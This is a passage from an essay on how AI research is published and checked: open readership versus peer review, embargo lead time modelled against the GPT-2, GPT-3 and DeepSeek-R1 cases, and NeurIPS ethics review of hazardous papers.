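The argument for open publication is that many readers can catch an error that a few referees miss. If three referees each have an independent 30% chance of noticing a certain error, at least one notices it about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Ordinary readers pay less attention, but if 200 of them each have an independent 2% chance, at least one notices it about 98% of the time. The same formula underlies the unilateralist's curse, though here the lone dissenter helps rather than harms. With these invented figures, a paper needs about 53 readers to match its three referees, and more if the readers share the same blind spots.

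Readers of a public paper may also know things that its referees don't. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, a paper on how machine-learning conferences handle mistakes, that NeurIPS received over 27,000 submissions in 2025 and that submissions have grown far faster than the supply of qualified referees. Committees have to take the referees they can get, but anyone with relevant knowledge can choose to read a public paper. If our hypothetical group posted its paper on finding software holes, the maintainers of the affected programs, whom few committees would think to ask, might read it and would know at once whether the holes were real.

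Readers who have a paper's data can also run checks that referees rarely attempt. In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined a paper that had the 18th-highest review scores at ICLR 2025. The paper introduced min-p, a rule for choosing each next word from the probabilities that a language model calculates, and its authors reported that min-p produced better and more varied text than older rules. The critics downloaded the authors' human ratings and found that a third of them, all for one rival rule, were missing from the analysis. The authors had also pooled every condition into a single statistical test. When the critics ran twelve separate comparisons and corrected for their number, they found an advantage for min-p in only one. They also reran the tests on mathematics problems and found no consistent advantage once each rule received the same amount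 of tuning.

Because the exchange was public, both sides had to correct themselves. The min-p authors put the missing ratings into a table, ran a new human study and dropped a claim about how many software projects used their rule. They also told the critics that their prompt format was wrong for most models. The critics repeated the work with the right format and got nearly the same results, though min-p now did better on two of twelve models.

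Replication may soon take less labour. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, released instructions that guide AI coding agents through a replication, along with twelve cases that an agent had worked through. If sceptics can use such agents to rebuild a published method, criminals presumably can too.

Conferences differ in how much public criticism they allow. ICML allowed no public comments until 2025, according to *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review*, while ICLR lets anyone comment on a submission during review. People can also discuss any paper with a DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) on the website PubPeer. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) proposes that machine-learning journals and conferences award badges when someone reproduces or replicates a published result and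 referees approve the report.

Safety researchers learn of a posted method on the same day as everyone else, and some of the errors they can catch are dangerous. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a paper that won an award at ICML 2022 for a technique that was supposed to train accurate models while protecting private data. Nicholas Carlini and two colleagues argued in a preprint that it protected privacy no better than a naive alternative. A hospital that had trusted the award might have exposed its patients' records. When a dangerous method does work, publication at least lets outsiders begin on countermeasures, which they could not do if only the inventors and perhaps a rival or two knew of it.

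### Early citations against prestigious venues

In *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?*, Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues (2024) studied how well peer review identifies important papers. They tested whether a paper's later citations are better predicted by where it appeared or by how often other authors cited it in the year after publication. They used yearly citation counts from the search engine Semantic Scholar for papers published from 2016 to 2019 in three collections: PubMed, which covers biomedicine and adds slightly over a million papers a year; arXiv, which adds about 100,000; and the ACL Anthology, which adds about 3,000 on computational linguistics.

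Early citations predicted later citations better than venue did in each of three analyses. Among the 3,710 ACL papers from 2016, citations in 2017 had a correlation of 0.85 with citations in 2019, while the correlation between appearing in a particular venue and 2019 citations never exceeded 0.12. Church and colleagues also compared groups of biomedical papers. Those with at least 20 citations in the year after publication averaged 56 citations in the fourth year, while papers in *Science*, the highest of the 50 venues compared, averaged 30. A single early citation was enough to put a group's average above that of 60% of the venues.

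The third analysis predicted each paper's percentile rank from its venue and early citations together. For the ACL papers, having ten or more early citations rather than none raised the predicted rank by about 55 points, while publication in a leading journal in the field raised it by about 7 points over the baseline.

Church and colleagues conclude that early citations are the better rule of thumb for deciding what to read, and they propose an alternative to reviewing called "Don't Do It". Authors would post everything on arXiv, and programme committees would consider only papers with early citations or a nomination from a thesis adviser or established industrial researcher. Nominators would agree to review four papers for each nomination. People who had cited a paper would make good referees because they had already read it, but authors could no longer be anonymous. Church and colleagues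 concede that authors can game citations and that the scheme may favour well-known researchers.

The comparison somewhat favors early citations, because they are an earlier reading of the quantity that Church and colleagues wanted to predict, while venue entered the correlations only as a yes or no. Most of the PubMed papers had also passed peer review, so the study doesn't show how the literature would look without referees. Readers also have to wait a year for early citations, the better predictor. Referees may still be poor judges of importance. Church and colleagues cite an experiment in which NeurIPS sent 10% of its 2014 submissions to two independent committees, whose decisions agreed more often than chance but surprisingly little.

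Above all, citations measure attention rather than truth or safety. Schaeffer and colleagues mention Doc2Vec, a 2014 method for representing documents as numbers. Other papers have cited it nearly 14,000 times, although its second author has said publicly that the results were not reproducible. As a hazard check, "Don't Do It" would act too late, because a dangerous method that worked well would collect early citations quickly, and a committee would examine it only after many people had started using it.

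Attention is also uneven. Of the roughly 1.12 million papers from 2016 in the data, 26% received no citation in the following year. People read papers without citing them, but many of these papers probably never had the 53 careful readers needed in the earlier calculation.

### Why corrections go unrewarded

Readers who find a mistake gain little by reporting it. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a researcher who discovered that a widely noticed comparison of training algorithms had used a badly tuned version of the competing algorithm. The researcher never wrote this up outside Twitter, because the field would not value the publication. Those who do write a critique must get it past referees who don't care about the original paper or, less often, helped write that paper. A published critique may still go unread. One reply to a famous paper on adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool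 a model) appeared in a respected online journal and received 2% as many citations as the original.

The large conferences have no editorial boards to remove flawed papers or attach corrections to them, and they cannot make authors withdraw them. Most critics therefore turn to blogs and social media, where the outcome of an argument can depend on who has more followers. Researchers defending a flawed paper can also point out that it passed peer review and the criticism did not.

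Schaeffer and colleagues propose that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each open a "Refutations and Critiques" track. Referees would judge whether submissions were rigorous, substantive, constructive and significant. The criticised authors could reply, and the conference would link each accepted critique to the original paper. The track would also take critiques of papers whose experiments can be repeated but whose conclusions go too far. Schaeffer and colleagues offered the min-p critique as a sample submission.

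Schaeffer and colleagues consider three objections. Important corrections sometimes get into the main programme already, but many do not. A special track might attract petty or hostile submissions, which they hope the criteria would keep out. And critics can be wrong. One group reported that a defence against adversarial examples had failed, then found errors in its own experiments and had to revise its claims. This last objection supports the proposal's main feature, peer review of the critiques. They want the public to keep checking papers, but they don't trust unrefereed argument to settle the outcome.

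NeurIPS took a step in this direction in 2026, when it made the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, a long-running competition to repeat published results, an official track. In its *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS acknowledges that the field rewards such studies poorly because it favors novelty, and it welcomes failed replications as much as successful ones. The challenge's own *MLRC 2026* (2026) lists 16 accepted papers, including the min-p critique, which won one of the awards.

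The track is still small for a conference with tens of thousands of submissions. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a separate journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, first accept each study, and the studies do not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. The call covers studies of papers that leading conferences and journals have published since 2025. As written, it excludes studies of preprints that never passed peer review, such as many company reports, for which public replication is often the only outside check.

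### Unfinished work and arXiv's limits

Avasthi, who wants readers to have a larger role, objected to arXiv's monthly submission limit the day after it took effect. The main complaint is that arXiv has begun to decide what is ready to share. arXiv advises submitters to send work that is "complete, polished, and ready to be shared", and Avasthi replies that preprint servers exist so that authors can make that judgement. A failed experiment or a single figure with its data may let another laboratory continue the work months or years before a finished paper would appear. AI tools let honest researchers produce such pieces much faster, so the limit most restricts those who work fastest and share openly.

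Avasthi proposes that arXiv sort papers by their evidence. Real work produces raw data, code and version histories, which are easy to attach and hard to fake in bulk. arXiv should quickly post papers that link their claims to such material, and software could check whether the statistics follow from the data. Papers without such material could wait.

That would probably improve validity, but it would also encourage authors to release hazardous material. If our group withheld its code to keep it from attackers, its paper would wait in the slow queue behind one from a less cautious group that released everything. arXiv would need an exception for authors who withhold material for safety reasons, and dishonest authors would abuse it.

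The limit has not reduced submissions so far. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, the first month under the new rule. Readers' time does not grow at that rate, so more papers compete for it. Avasthi argues that machines should do more of the checking. That may work for arithmetic and missing data, but it is less clear whether software can judge what a new method would let a criminal do.

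### Who can read a result, and who can test it

Large AI conferences put their papers online for free, so for most AI research the access argument is about time rather than money. Before a conference, the company's staff, the referees and perhaps the referees' colleagues know about a result. An independent safety researcher, or one at a small charity or a university far from the big laboratories, usually has no such connections. If papers stayed private until publication, this researcher would start about six months behind, often studying models that developers had already replaced. Sharing risky work only with vetted people puts such researchers at a similar disadvantage, because the people doing the vetting will tend to start with people they know.

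Preprints do less to equalise the ability to test a result. The min-p critics could reanalyse the human ratings on an ordinary computer, but their benchmark runs took about 6,000 hours on a specialised Nvidia chip. At a rental price of two dollars an hour, those runs would cost $12,000, which is little for a company but a lot for a student without a grant. arXiv's endorsement rule also makes it harder for newcomers to post a reply.

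### Warnings after release

The main objection to relying on readers is that a reader who finds a hazard in a posted paper can warn people about it but cannot recall the paper. Refuting a false result ends much of the damage because people can stop relying on it, but a dangerous true result remains just as dangerous after someone points out the hazard, and the warning may draw attackers to it.

A larger readership raises both the chance that someone recognises a paper's danger and the chance that someone misuses its method. If 1,000 people read a paper and each has a 1% chance of recognising its danger, someone almost certainly will. If each also has a 0.1% chance of misusing the method, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%.

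Defenders of open publication can reply that a paper can't be recalled after private review either. When referees miss a danger, the paper comes out with their approval and no warning. If several groups are close to the same method and one stays silent, the others may use it while the public remains unaware of it. Authors can also publish a paper but withhold whatever would make the work easiest to misuse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that when the Chinese company Z.ai launched its model GLM-5.3 in 2026, it sold access immediately but delayed the open weights because of cybersecurity risk. The weights were due about two weeks later.

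That reply is strongest where a warning leads to a repair, as with a software flaw that its maker can patch, and where the paper is of little use without the weights. It is much weaker for a training method that a competent team could rebuild from the text and that nobody knows how to counter. Z.ai's delay also depended on the company recognising the risk before release. If the authors see no danger, the first outsider to notice it will do so after publication, when others may already have copied the paper.

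## Would delaying a paper keep its method contained?

Authors who think their paper is dangerous can put it under an embargo, agreeing to keep the finished result private for a set period. This is meant to give defenders lead time before other people have the method. A six-month embargo gives six months of lead time only if nobody else finds the method and nobody leaks it in the meantime.

### How quickly researchers pick up a preprint

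Citations are the most plentiful evidence of how papers spread. Miura and Sakata (2026), in *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals*, matched about three million preprints from six servers, including arXiv, with the reference lists of long-established journals, mainly in biology and medicine. They calculated a likelihood ratio by dividing preprints' share of the journals' references by their share of all the papers available to cite. The ratio would be 1 if journal authors did not care whether a paper was a preprint. If preprints were 10% of the available papers but 1% of references, it would be 0.1.

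Miura and Sakata found that journal authors cite preprints 10 to 20 times less often than they would if they were indifferent to whether a source was a preprint. The ratio of actual to expected citations grew exponentially from 2014 to 2021. At the peak, more than 18% of journal articles cited at least one preprint that later appeared in a journal, and nearly 19% cited at least one that no journal had published within two years of posting. By 2022 the ratio had fallen to about half its 2021 level, which they attribute to lost trust in preprints during the pandemic. The median gap between a preprint and the journal article citing it stayed at one and a half to two years throughout.

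The study is weak evidence, though, of how fast a risky AI method would spread. The gap includes the months that the citing article spent in review. The figures leave out preprints that cite other preprints, which is probably the most common way methods spread in AI. Citations also don't track misuse, because people who misuse a method don't cite it.

*The potential of preprints to accelerate scholarly communication* (2013) followed 9,684 particle physics preprints that appeared in one leading journal between 1997 and 2010. Of these, 69.5% were first cited before the journal version came out, most often about two months before. Many of those citations would presumably have come later if the papers had been released only in the journal.

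Measurements for AI are cruder. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examined 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences between 2000 and 2024, and measured how long those with at least 25 citations took to reach 25. The average fell from about 1,150 days to about 700. The paper credits arXiv and the code-sharing site GitHub, but that is a conjecture, because AI research also grew enormously over the same years, and more authors produce more citations regardless of how papers are released. The average for recent papers is also biased downward, since a 2023 paper counts only if it reached 25 citations quickly.

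*Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) examined first citations in a neighbouring field. Papers cited within six months had a free copy on Google Scholar after 3.8 months on average, compared with 5.6 months for papers cited later. This fits the idea that early access speeds uptake, but over half of the citations to the papers cited sooner were self-citations, which did not depend on a preprint.

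Reuse also depends on what authors release besides the paper. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) found that papers with public code at five large conferences averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it, though this may be because well-known laboratories share code more often. Most authors don't seem to release their code. *Paper2Code* (2025) estimated that only 19.5% of the papers accepted by ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS in 2024 provided official code, although it counted only links in abstracts and so probably missed some. It also introduced an AI system that writes the code from the paper alone, and the errors in that code took little time to correct. As such tools improve, withholding code will slow imitators less.

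### GPT-2: a public paper and private weights

None of these studies can show what would have happened if the authors had waited. Cases in which a developer withheld something come closer to showing this.

When OpenAI published its GPT-2 paper in February 2019, it released only the smallest of the model's four versions. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI explained that it was withholding the larger models, the training data and the training code because people might use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion.

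| 2019 | OpenAI releases | Other groups |
|---|---|---|
| February | Paper and model with 124 million parameters | |
| May | 355 million parameters | University of Washington and Allen Institute for AI announce Grover, a similar model, and hold back its larger versions |
| August | 774 million parameters | Brown University students release a replica of the full model; Nvidia trains a model with 8.3 billion parameters |
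| November | Full model, 1.5 billion parameters | |

In August, six months after withholding the full GPT-2 model, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had publicly released a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, had planned to publish a replica but decided against it after talking to other researchers.

Then two master's students at Brown, with no experience of language modelling, released their own replication of GPT-2. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimate in *OpenGPT-2* that it cost about $50,000 in cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted the code for Grover, another model whose developers had cautiously released only part of their work, and this helped them undo OpenAI's partial release. The GPT-2 paper gave few details about how OpenAI had cleaned its training text, so the students devised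 their own filters. Their model still scored about as well as GPT-2 on most test texts.

This looks like the unilateralist's curse, since several groups held back and one release was enough to make the model public. The Brown group gave considered reasons for publishing, arguing that many others could do the same work and that large language models were the best tool for detecting text written by such models. OpenAI released the full version of GPT-2 about three months later.

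There may have been little harm for the delay to prevent. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) report in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that OpenAI monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they had the skill or plans to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. OpenAI thought press coverage of its announcement had prompted the interest. It also admitted it might have missed more capable groups, such as governments.

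GPT-2 is better evidence about withholding weights than about delaying papers, because its paper was public throughout. The paper described a larger version of an earlier OpenAI model, with more than ten times the parameters and data, so any reader knew what to build. Even so, withholding the weights gained about six months. Weights can also leak much sooner. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion online before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after online access began.

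### GPT-3: expensive to copy

GPT-3's capabilities took much longer than GPT-2's to reach the public. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper in May 2020. According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months. But outside researchers could not obtain the weights of a model as good as GPT-3 until Meta released OPT-175B, 23 months after the paper.

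Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found that computing power was the main obstacle to replicating GPT-3. It estimates that OpenAI spent $49 million on computing for GPT-3, including trial runs, and that Meta spent $6 million on its replica two years later. The method was not a great obstacle because most of its details were public. Publicity about GPT-3's abilities did the most to speed up other developers. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers and computers, and apparently lacked only the insight that such models would be so useful. On this account, the paper's claim about what GPT-3 could do spread the method more than its technical description did, which is an example of what Bostrom calls an idea hazard.

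The same study, by Rethink Priorities, is the closest thing to direct evidence on delayed papers. It estimates that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. Both delays seem partly intended to postpone wide access to a powerful model. Rethink Priorities thinks both probably slowed the spread of such models significantly, but it did not measure by how much. It also guesses that rivals would have needed six months if OpenAI had published neither the GPT-3 paper nor the earlier research it relied on, about how models improve with size. It gives a 90% chance that the true figure is between one and 18 months.

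### Reasoning models: o1, R1 and Kimi k1.5

In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said it had used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. The company did not publish the details of its method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, an early example of the secrecy that large AI companies now often keep about their methods.

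The method stayed secret for about four months. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025 (Shibu, 2025, *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work*). That month Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, described a similar approach in its report on Kimi k1.5, which *Beyond Model Scaling* (2026) lists as *Scaling reinforcement learning with LLMs*.

The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) is fairly simple. DeepSeek took an existing language model and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer program could check. For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a fixed rule gave each answer a reward r for being correct and properly laid out. An algorithm called GRPO then compared every answer with the rest of its group:

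A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each good answer gets a value of about +1.7 and each bad one about −0.6. Training then makes answers with positive values more likely, with a limit on the size of each adjustment. Over 10,400 training steps, the model's score on a difficult American school mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, though the model had no human-written reasoning to imitate. DeepSeek added further stages to make the reasoning readable and improve the model at other tasks.

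Replications of DeepSeek-R1 followed within weeks. By May 2025 there were enough for Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) to survey them in *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1*. Readers can use the survey to roughly separate what other groups took from R1's weights, what they took from the paper, and what they could have had without either.

Many groups needed only R1's answers. They had R1 write out its reasoning on a set of problems, then trained a smaller model to imitate it. Zhang and colleagues list eight such datasets from outside DeepSeek, ranging from 817 examples to 1.4 million. R1 wrote some or all of the reasoning in each. Two models with 32 billion parameters, trained this way by separate groups, scored 72.7% and 73.0% on the same mathematics competition. DeepSeek's own model of that size, also trained on R1's answers, scored 72.6%. An embargo on the paper alone would hardly have slowed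 this work. Withholding the weights might not have stopped it either, because a website that displayed R1's reasoning would have supplied the same material. Researchers could not do this openly with o1 because, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) notes, they could not see its reasoning.

Other groups copied the reinforcement learning itself, and here the paper mattered more. Huan Sun, an AI researcher, told Scientific American (*Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, 2025) that R1 might have inspired almost all of that year's reinforcement learning on language models in some way. Yet the algorithm had been public since 2024, and Zhang and colleagues complained that DeepSeek had not released its training data or settings. Groups that tried to replicate the work reached comparable results anyway. The paper's main contribution may therefore have been to convince people that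 such a simple method was enough.

DeepScaleR, a February 2025 model cited by *RLVE* (2025), combined the two routes. Its developers announced in their title that it surpassed an early version of o1 with only 1.5 billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning but started from one of the small models DeepSeek had released alongside R1, so their result depended on DeepSeek's weights as well as its method.

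Moonshot's Kimi report would have been available even if DeepSeek had published nothing. It came out so close to the R1 paper that neither team could have learned the method from the other's publication. Nature published the refereed version of the R1 paper in September 2025, after a review that also covered the model's safety. If DeepSeek had waited until then to publish, the Kimi report would already have been public for about eight months.

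It is harder to say how independent either company was of OpenAI. Both knew from the o1 announcement that reinforcement learning on reasoning worked. OpenAI and David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, also suggested that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but *Did DeepSeek copy ChatGPT to make new AI chatbot?* (O'Brien and Chan, 2025) reported that neither had disclosed specific evidence. If DeepSeek did so, it would have needed longer without those outputs, and four months underestimates how long an unaided rival would take.

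Methods for removing safeguards from open models have also spread, and delaying a paper about them cannot bring back weights that people have already downloaded.

### An illustrative model of lead time

A simple model shows how the value of an embargo depends on how close others are. Suppose that someone else would find the method after a random time T, with an average of m months, and that the chance of discovery is the same in every month that it remains unfound. T then follows an exponential distribution, and the chance that nobody has found the method after t months is e^(−t/m). An embargo of length D gives a lead time of D if nobody finds the method before it ends, and of T if somebody does. Adding up the chance that the method is still private over the D months gives the expected lead time:

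L = m(1 − e^(−D/m)).

| Average time until others find it (m) | 3-month embargo | 6-month embargo | 12-month embargo | Chance the method is still private after 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | under 1% |
| 4 months | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 22% |
| 6 months | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.2 | 37% |
| 24 months | 2.8 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 78% |

The first three columns of results give the expected lead time in months. These figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured m for any method. The four-month value of m is roughly the gap between o1 and R1, and the six-month value is Rethink Priorities' guess for GPT-3. If m is four months, a three-month embargo gives a lead of 2.1 months, and doubling the embargo adds only one more. Keeping a paper private for the six months of conference review would gain about three months for a method like R1's and more than five for a method that nobody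 else was close to.

The more groups work on a problem, the sooner one of them is likely to rediscover a withheld method. If ten groups work independently and each would need 40 months on average, the first will succeed after about four months on average. Each new laboratory therefore shortens the lead time an embargo can give, even if it is no better at research than the others.

The model uses a constant chance of discovery, but an announcement like OpenAI's can raise that chance suddenly. It also treats the method as no longer contained as soon as anyone else has it. DeepMind had a model better than GPT-3 for about a year before it published the Gopher paper, and a method stays contained for longer than the formula predicts when a group keeps quiet like this. A hostile group could also keep quiet, and defenders would then have no lead time and no way of knowing that.

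The model also doesn't account for the cost of using a published method. Although the GPT-3 paper was public, it took 23 months for outside researchers to get the weights of a model as good as GPT-3, and a six-month embargo would have added at most six months. When a method is cheap, like training small reasoning models on R1's answers, cost hardly delays others, so any lead time has to come from secrecy.

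The lead time also has to be useful to someone. OpenAI spent part of the nine months before GPT-2's full release working on a program to detect the model's text. The program reached about 95% accuracy, which OpenAI did not consider enough for it to work alone. The formula also does not subtract what honest users and independent safety researchers lose by waiting.

Developers can lengthen the lead time by keeping quiet about the result itself, but people outside the laboratory can't prepare for an ability they have never heard of. A developer that wants them to use the lead time has to tell at least some of them, and each person it tells might leak the result.

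## Does peer review look for safety problems?

An embargo that lasts through peer review is easier to justify if referees use the time to look for dangers. The large AI conferences have asked referees to consider harm since 2020. In 2025, Nature reviewed DeepSeek-R1, whose weights were already public.

### Ethics review at NeurIPS

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) describes how NeurIPS used the broader impact statements it required in 2020. Referees checked whether authors had addressed broader impacts adequately, but NeurIPS would not reject a paper for its statement alone. Referees could also flag papers that raised ethical concerns, and the organisers sent those with strong technical reviews to a pool of ethics advisers. Only 13 of the 9,467 submissions reached the advisers. NeurIPS rejected four of them and accepted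 seven on condition that the authors rewrote the impact statement or removed problematic data.

Outsiders could not tell why the four papers had failed. The theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021) acknowledged that the authors might have broken professional rules or used biased data, but saw "a fine line" between rejecting papers for those reasons and rejecting them because the committee disliked their questions or findings.

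In 2021, when a checklist replaced its compulsory statement, NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers and assigned them every flagged paper, including those likely to fail on technical grounds. Bengio, Raji and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* that the organisers wanted to prompt authors to reflect, not to police submissions.

NeurIPS (2023) counted 474 flagged papers in 2022 and 502 in 2023. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) gives a total of 500 for 2022. The 2022 and 2023 figures in the table include a separate track for datasets, where flags were far more common.

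| Conference | Submissions | Flagged papers | Reported outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 9,467 | 13 passed to ethics advisers | 4 rejected, 7 accepted conditionally |
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 (2.9%) | 1 rejected, 8 accepted conditionally |
| 2022 | 10,858 | 474 (4.4%) | Ethics chairs recommended rejection or conditional acceptance for 4 dataset papers |
| 2023 | 13,321 | 502 (3.8%) | Not given |

An ethics flag almost never stopped a paper. All eight papers conditionally accepted in 2021 were published, and the only main-track paper rejected on ethical grounds was turned down because its authors could not have made the necessary changes before the final deadline. Flagged papers had a lower acceptance rate than submissions overall (16% against 25.6%), but that may have had little to do with ethics, since some referees flagged papers because they thought them badly presented.

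Referees also disagreed about which papers to flag. In a 2021 experiment on consistency, NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two independent committees each. The first committees flagged 23 papers and the second flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. When one committee flagged a paper, the other did so only about 13% of the time. Mistaken flags explain part of this disagreement. Both ethics reviewers found no problem in about 35% of the flagged papers that had two ethics reviews. Leaving out a similar share of the 23 papers raises the chance of agreement to about 20%.

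An earlier calculation found that review would contain about 18% of dangerous papers, assuming that referees recognise 70% of those they see. If they recognise only 20%, review would contain about 5%. This estimate is rough because the flags at NeurIPS covered all kinds of ethical concerns, and referees may be better or worse at spotting dangerous methods in particular.

Referees missed some troubling papers. Late in the 2021 review, the organisers searched the submissions for the names of datasets whose creators had withdrawn them, and for work on surveillance or on generating faces and voices. They found papers that nobody had flagged. The 2022 organisers ran a similar search and found more. They also checked 115 papers that referees had flagged without choosing a category, and saw no apparent problem in 103.

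Most of the concerns that referees raised had little to do with misuse. Of the 395 papers flagged in the main track in 2023, 122 raised questions of discrimination or bias, 91 of privacy and security, and 76 of inappropriate applications (a paper could fall into several categories). Bengio and colleagues also list some hazards that came up, including text and image generators that could be used in misinformation campaigns, and papers that described attacks on live systems without adequate warning to the operators. But the form had no category for a general method that makes AI systems more capable, such as the training recipe for R1.

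### The rules in 2025 and 2026

The current NeurIPS code of ethics (2026) is more specific about danger. Under the code, authors should consider whether people could use their technology to injure or kill, and they may not do research whose main goal is to make weapons deadlier. They should release models with a high risk of misuse only with safeguards, and anyone who exposes a flaw in a system should follow its owner's disclosure procedure. The code also requires authors to provide enough information for others to reproduce their results, but it has no guidance for cases where that information is itself dangerous.

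The NeurIPS 2026 review form lets referees flag "safety and security" separately from data privacy. Ethics reviewers then comment on the paper but cannot reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases, however good the science. The handbook for referees also covers papers that fail to mention the dual-use implications of their methods. Referees may ask for a revision, or reject the paper and encourage the authors to submit it to another conference.

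Under these rules, the hypothetical group with a model for finding software holes would probably get its paper accepted if it warned the makers of the affected programs, put some safeguard on the model and added a paragraph about how criminals might use it. This is roughly what Hecht and colleagues proposed in 2018. If the group left out the paragraph and NeurIPS rejected the paper, it could submit the same method elsewhere, which the handbook encourages.

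The system depends on authors foreseeing harm, which scientists in other fields have found difficult. Prunkl and colleagues describe an experiment in which a British research funder required nanoscience applicants to list the environmental, health and social risks of their projects. Very few mentioned environmental effects and none mentioned future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety, and some later said they had felt "out of their depth". Those who looked further ahead had brought in specialists from other disciplines.

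ICML has similar but looser arrangements, as does ICLR with its code of ethics. ICML's impact statement does not count toward the page limit. In 2025, ICML's ethics guidance covered topics such as personal data, copyright and compliance with the EU's AI Act.

The shortage of qualified referees probably makes hazards harder to spot. According to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025), the main track received 21,575 valid submissions in 2025, more than twice as many as in 2020, and had 20,518 reviewers. The chairs acknowledged that even experienced referees may struggle with topics whose expert communities are still forming. New dangers are likely to arise in such topics. The chairs also saw referees raise a paper's score just to end an argument with its authors, then criticise it in private.

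Referees under this pressure miss even simple problems. The Decoder's *Over 100 fake citations slip through peer review at top AI conference* describes an analysis by GPTZero, a company that detects AI-written text. GPTZero examined 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted for NeurIPS 2025 and found at least 100 invented references in 51 papers. Looking up the titles would have exposed them. Referees pay more attention to methods than to reference lists, so this is only indirect evidence of how they would handle a hazard.

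Conferences have responded mainly by putting pressure on referees. ICML required each 2026 submission to nominate a qualified reviewer, and warned that reviewers who neglected their duties might have all their own papers rejected. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected 11 papers because a co-author had been grossly negligent as a reviewer, more than it rejected on ethical grounds in the 2020 and 2021 main tracks combined.

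Ethics reviewers are probably not the main shortage. At the 2023 rate of 3.2%, referees would have flagged about 690 main-track papers in 2025. Giving each paper two ethics reviews would take 276 people reviewing five papers each, and 396 people volunteered in 2023. NeurIPS (2026) also limited ethics reviewers to five papers each and gave them two weeks in July, the first of which coincided with ICML. More volunteers would help with the deadline, but ethics reviewers mainly see the papers that ordinary referees flag.

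### Posting a paper while referees read it

None of the three conferences asks authors to keep a paper private during review. NeurIPS does not reject a submission for having a version online with the authors' names, but referees must not search for it, and authors who advertise a submission too aggressively may be breaking the rules. ICML also lets authors post versions with their names, according to BestHub's *What New AI Policies Are Shaping ICML 2026 Submissions?*. ICLR makes submissions public, without names, during review.

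These rules are meant to let authors claim credit for an idea through a dated public record, while anonymity keeps their reputation from influencing referees. One provision slightly helps groups that would rather wait to post their work. NeurIPS treated papers that appeared online after 1 March 2026 as contemporaneous with that year's submissions, so a group that kept its work private until the deadline would not be rejected because a rival had posted something similar in April. The group would lose that protection if it waited another year.

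The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs leading conferences on language processing, was stricter until 2024. It had an anonymity period, from a month before the submission deadline until the decision, when authors could not post a preprint under their own names. The rule worked poorly as an embargo because authors could avoid it by posting earlier, but it made some authors hold papers back for months.

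Much of the debate about such rules concerns whether famous authors gain from early posting. Wang et al. found that from 2017 to 2020, ICLR accepted an average of 49.4% of the submissions that were on arXiv before its decisions, against 32.7% of the others. That gap does not prove that posting helps, because authors may post their best papers first, and some of the preprints may have been improved versions of papers rejected earlier.

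Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to separate the effect of posting from the quality of the papers. Among 10,297 submissions to ICLR from 2018 to 2022, they found 1,486 that had gone on arXiv before the reviewing deadline. They paired each with a paper that had not, matching them on 18 characteristics such as topic, length and the authors' earlier citations. This left differences in quality that nobody could measure directly, so they used later citations as a stand-in. They counted these over a fixed period from each paper's first appearance, to stop early papers from benefiting simply by being older. If posting itself does not affect whether a paper becomes highly cited, then any citation gap between the two groups should reflect quality, and it can be subtracted:

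effect of posting = (gap in acceptance rate) − (gap in share of highly cited papers).

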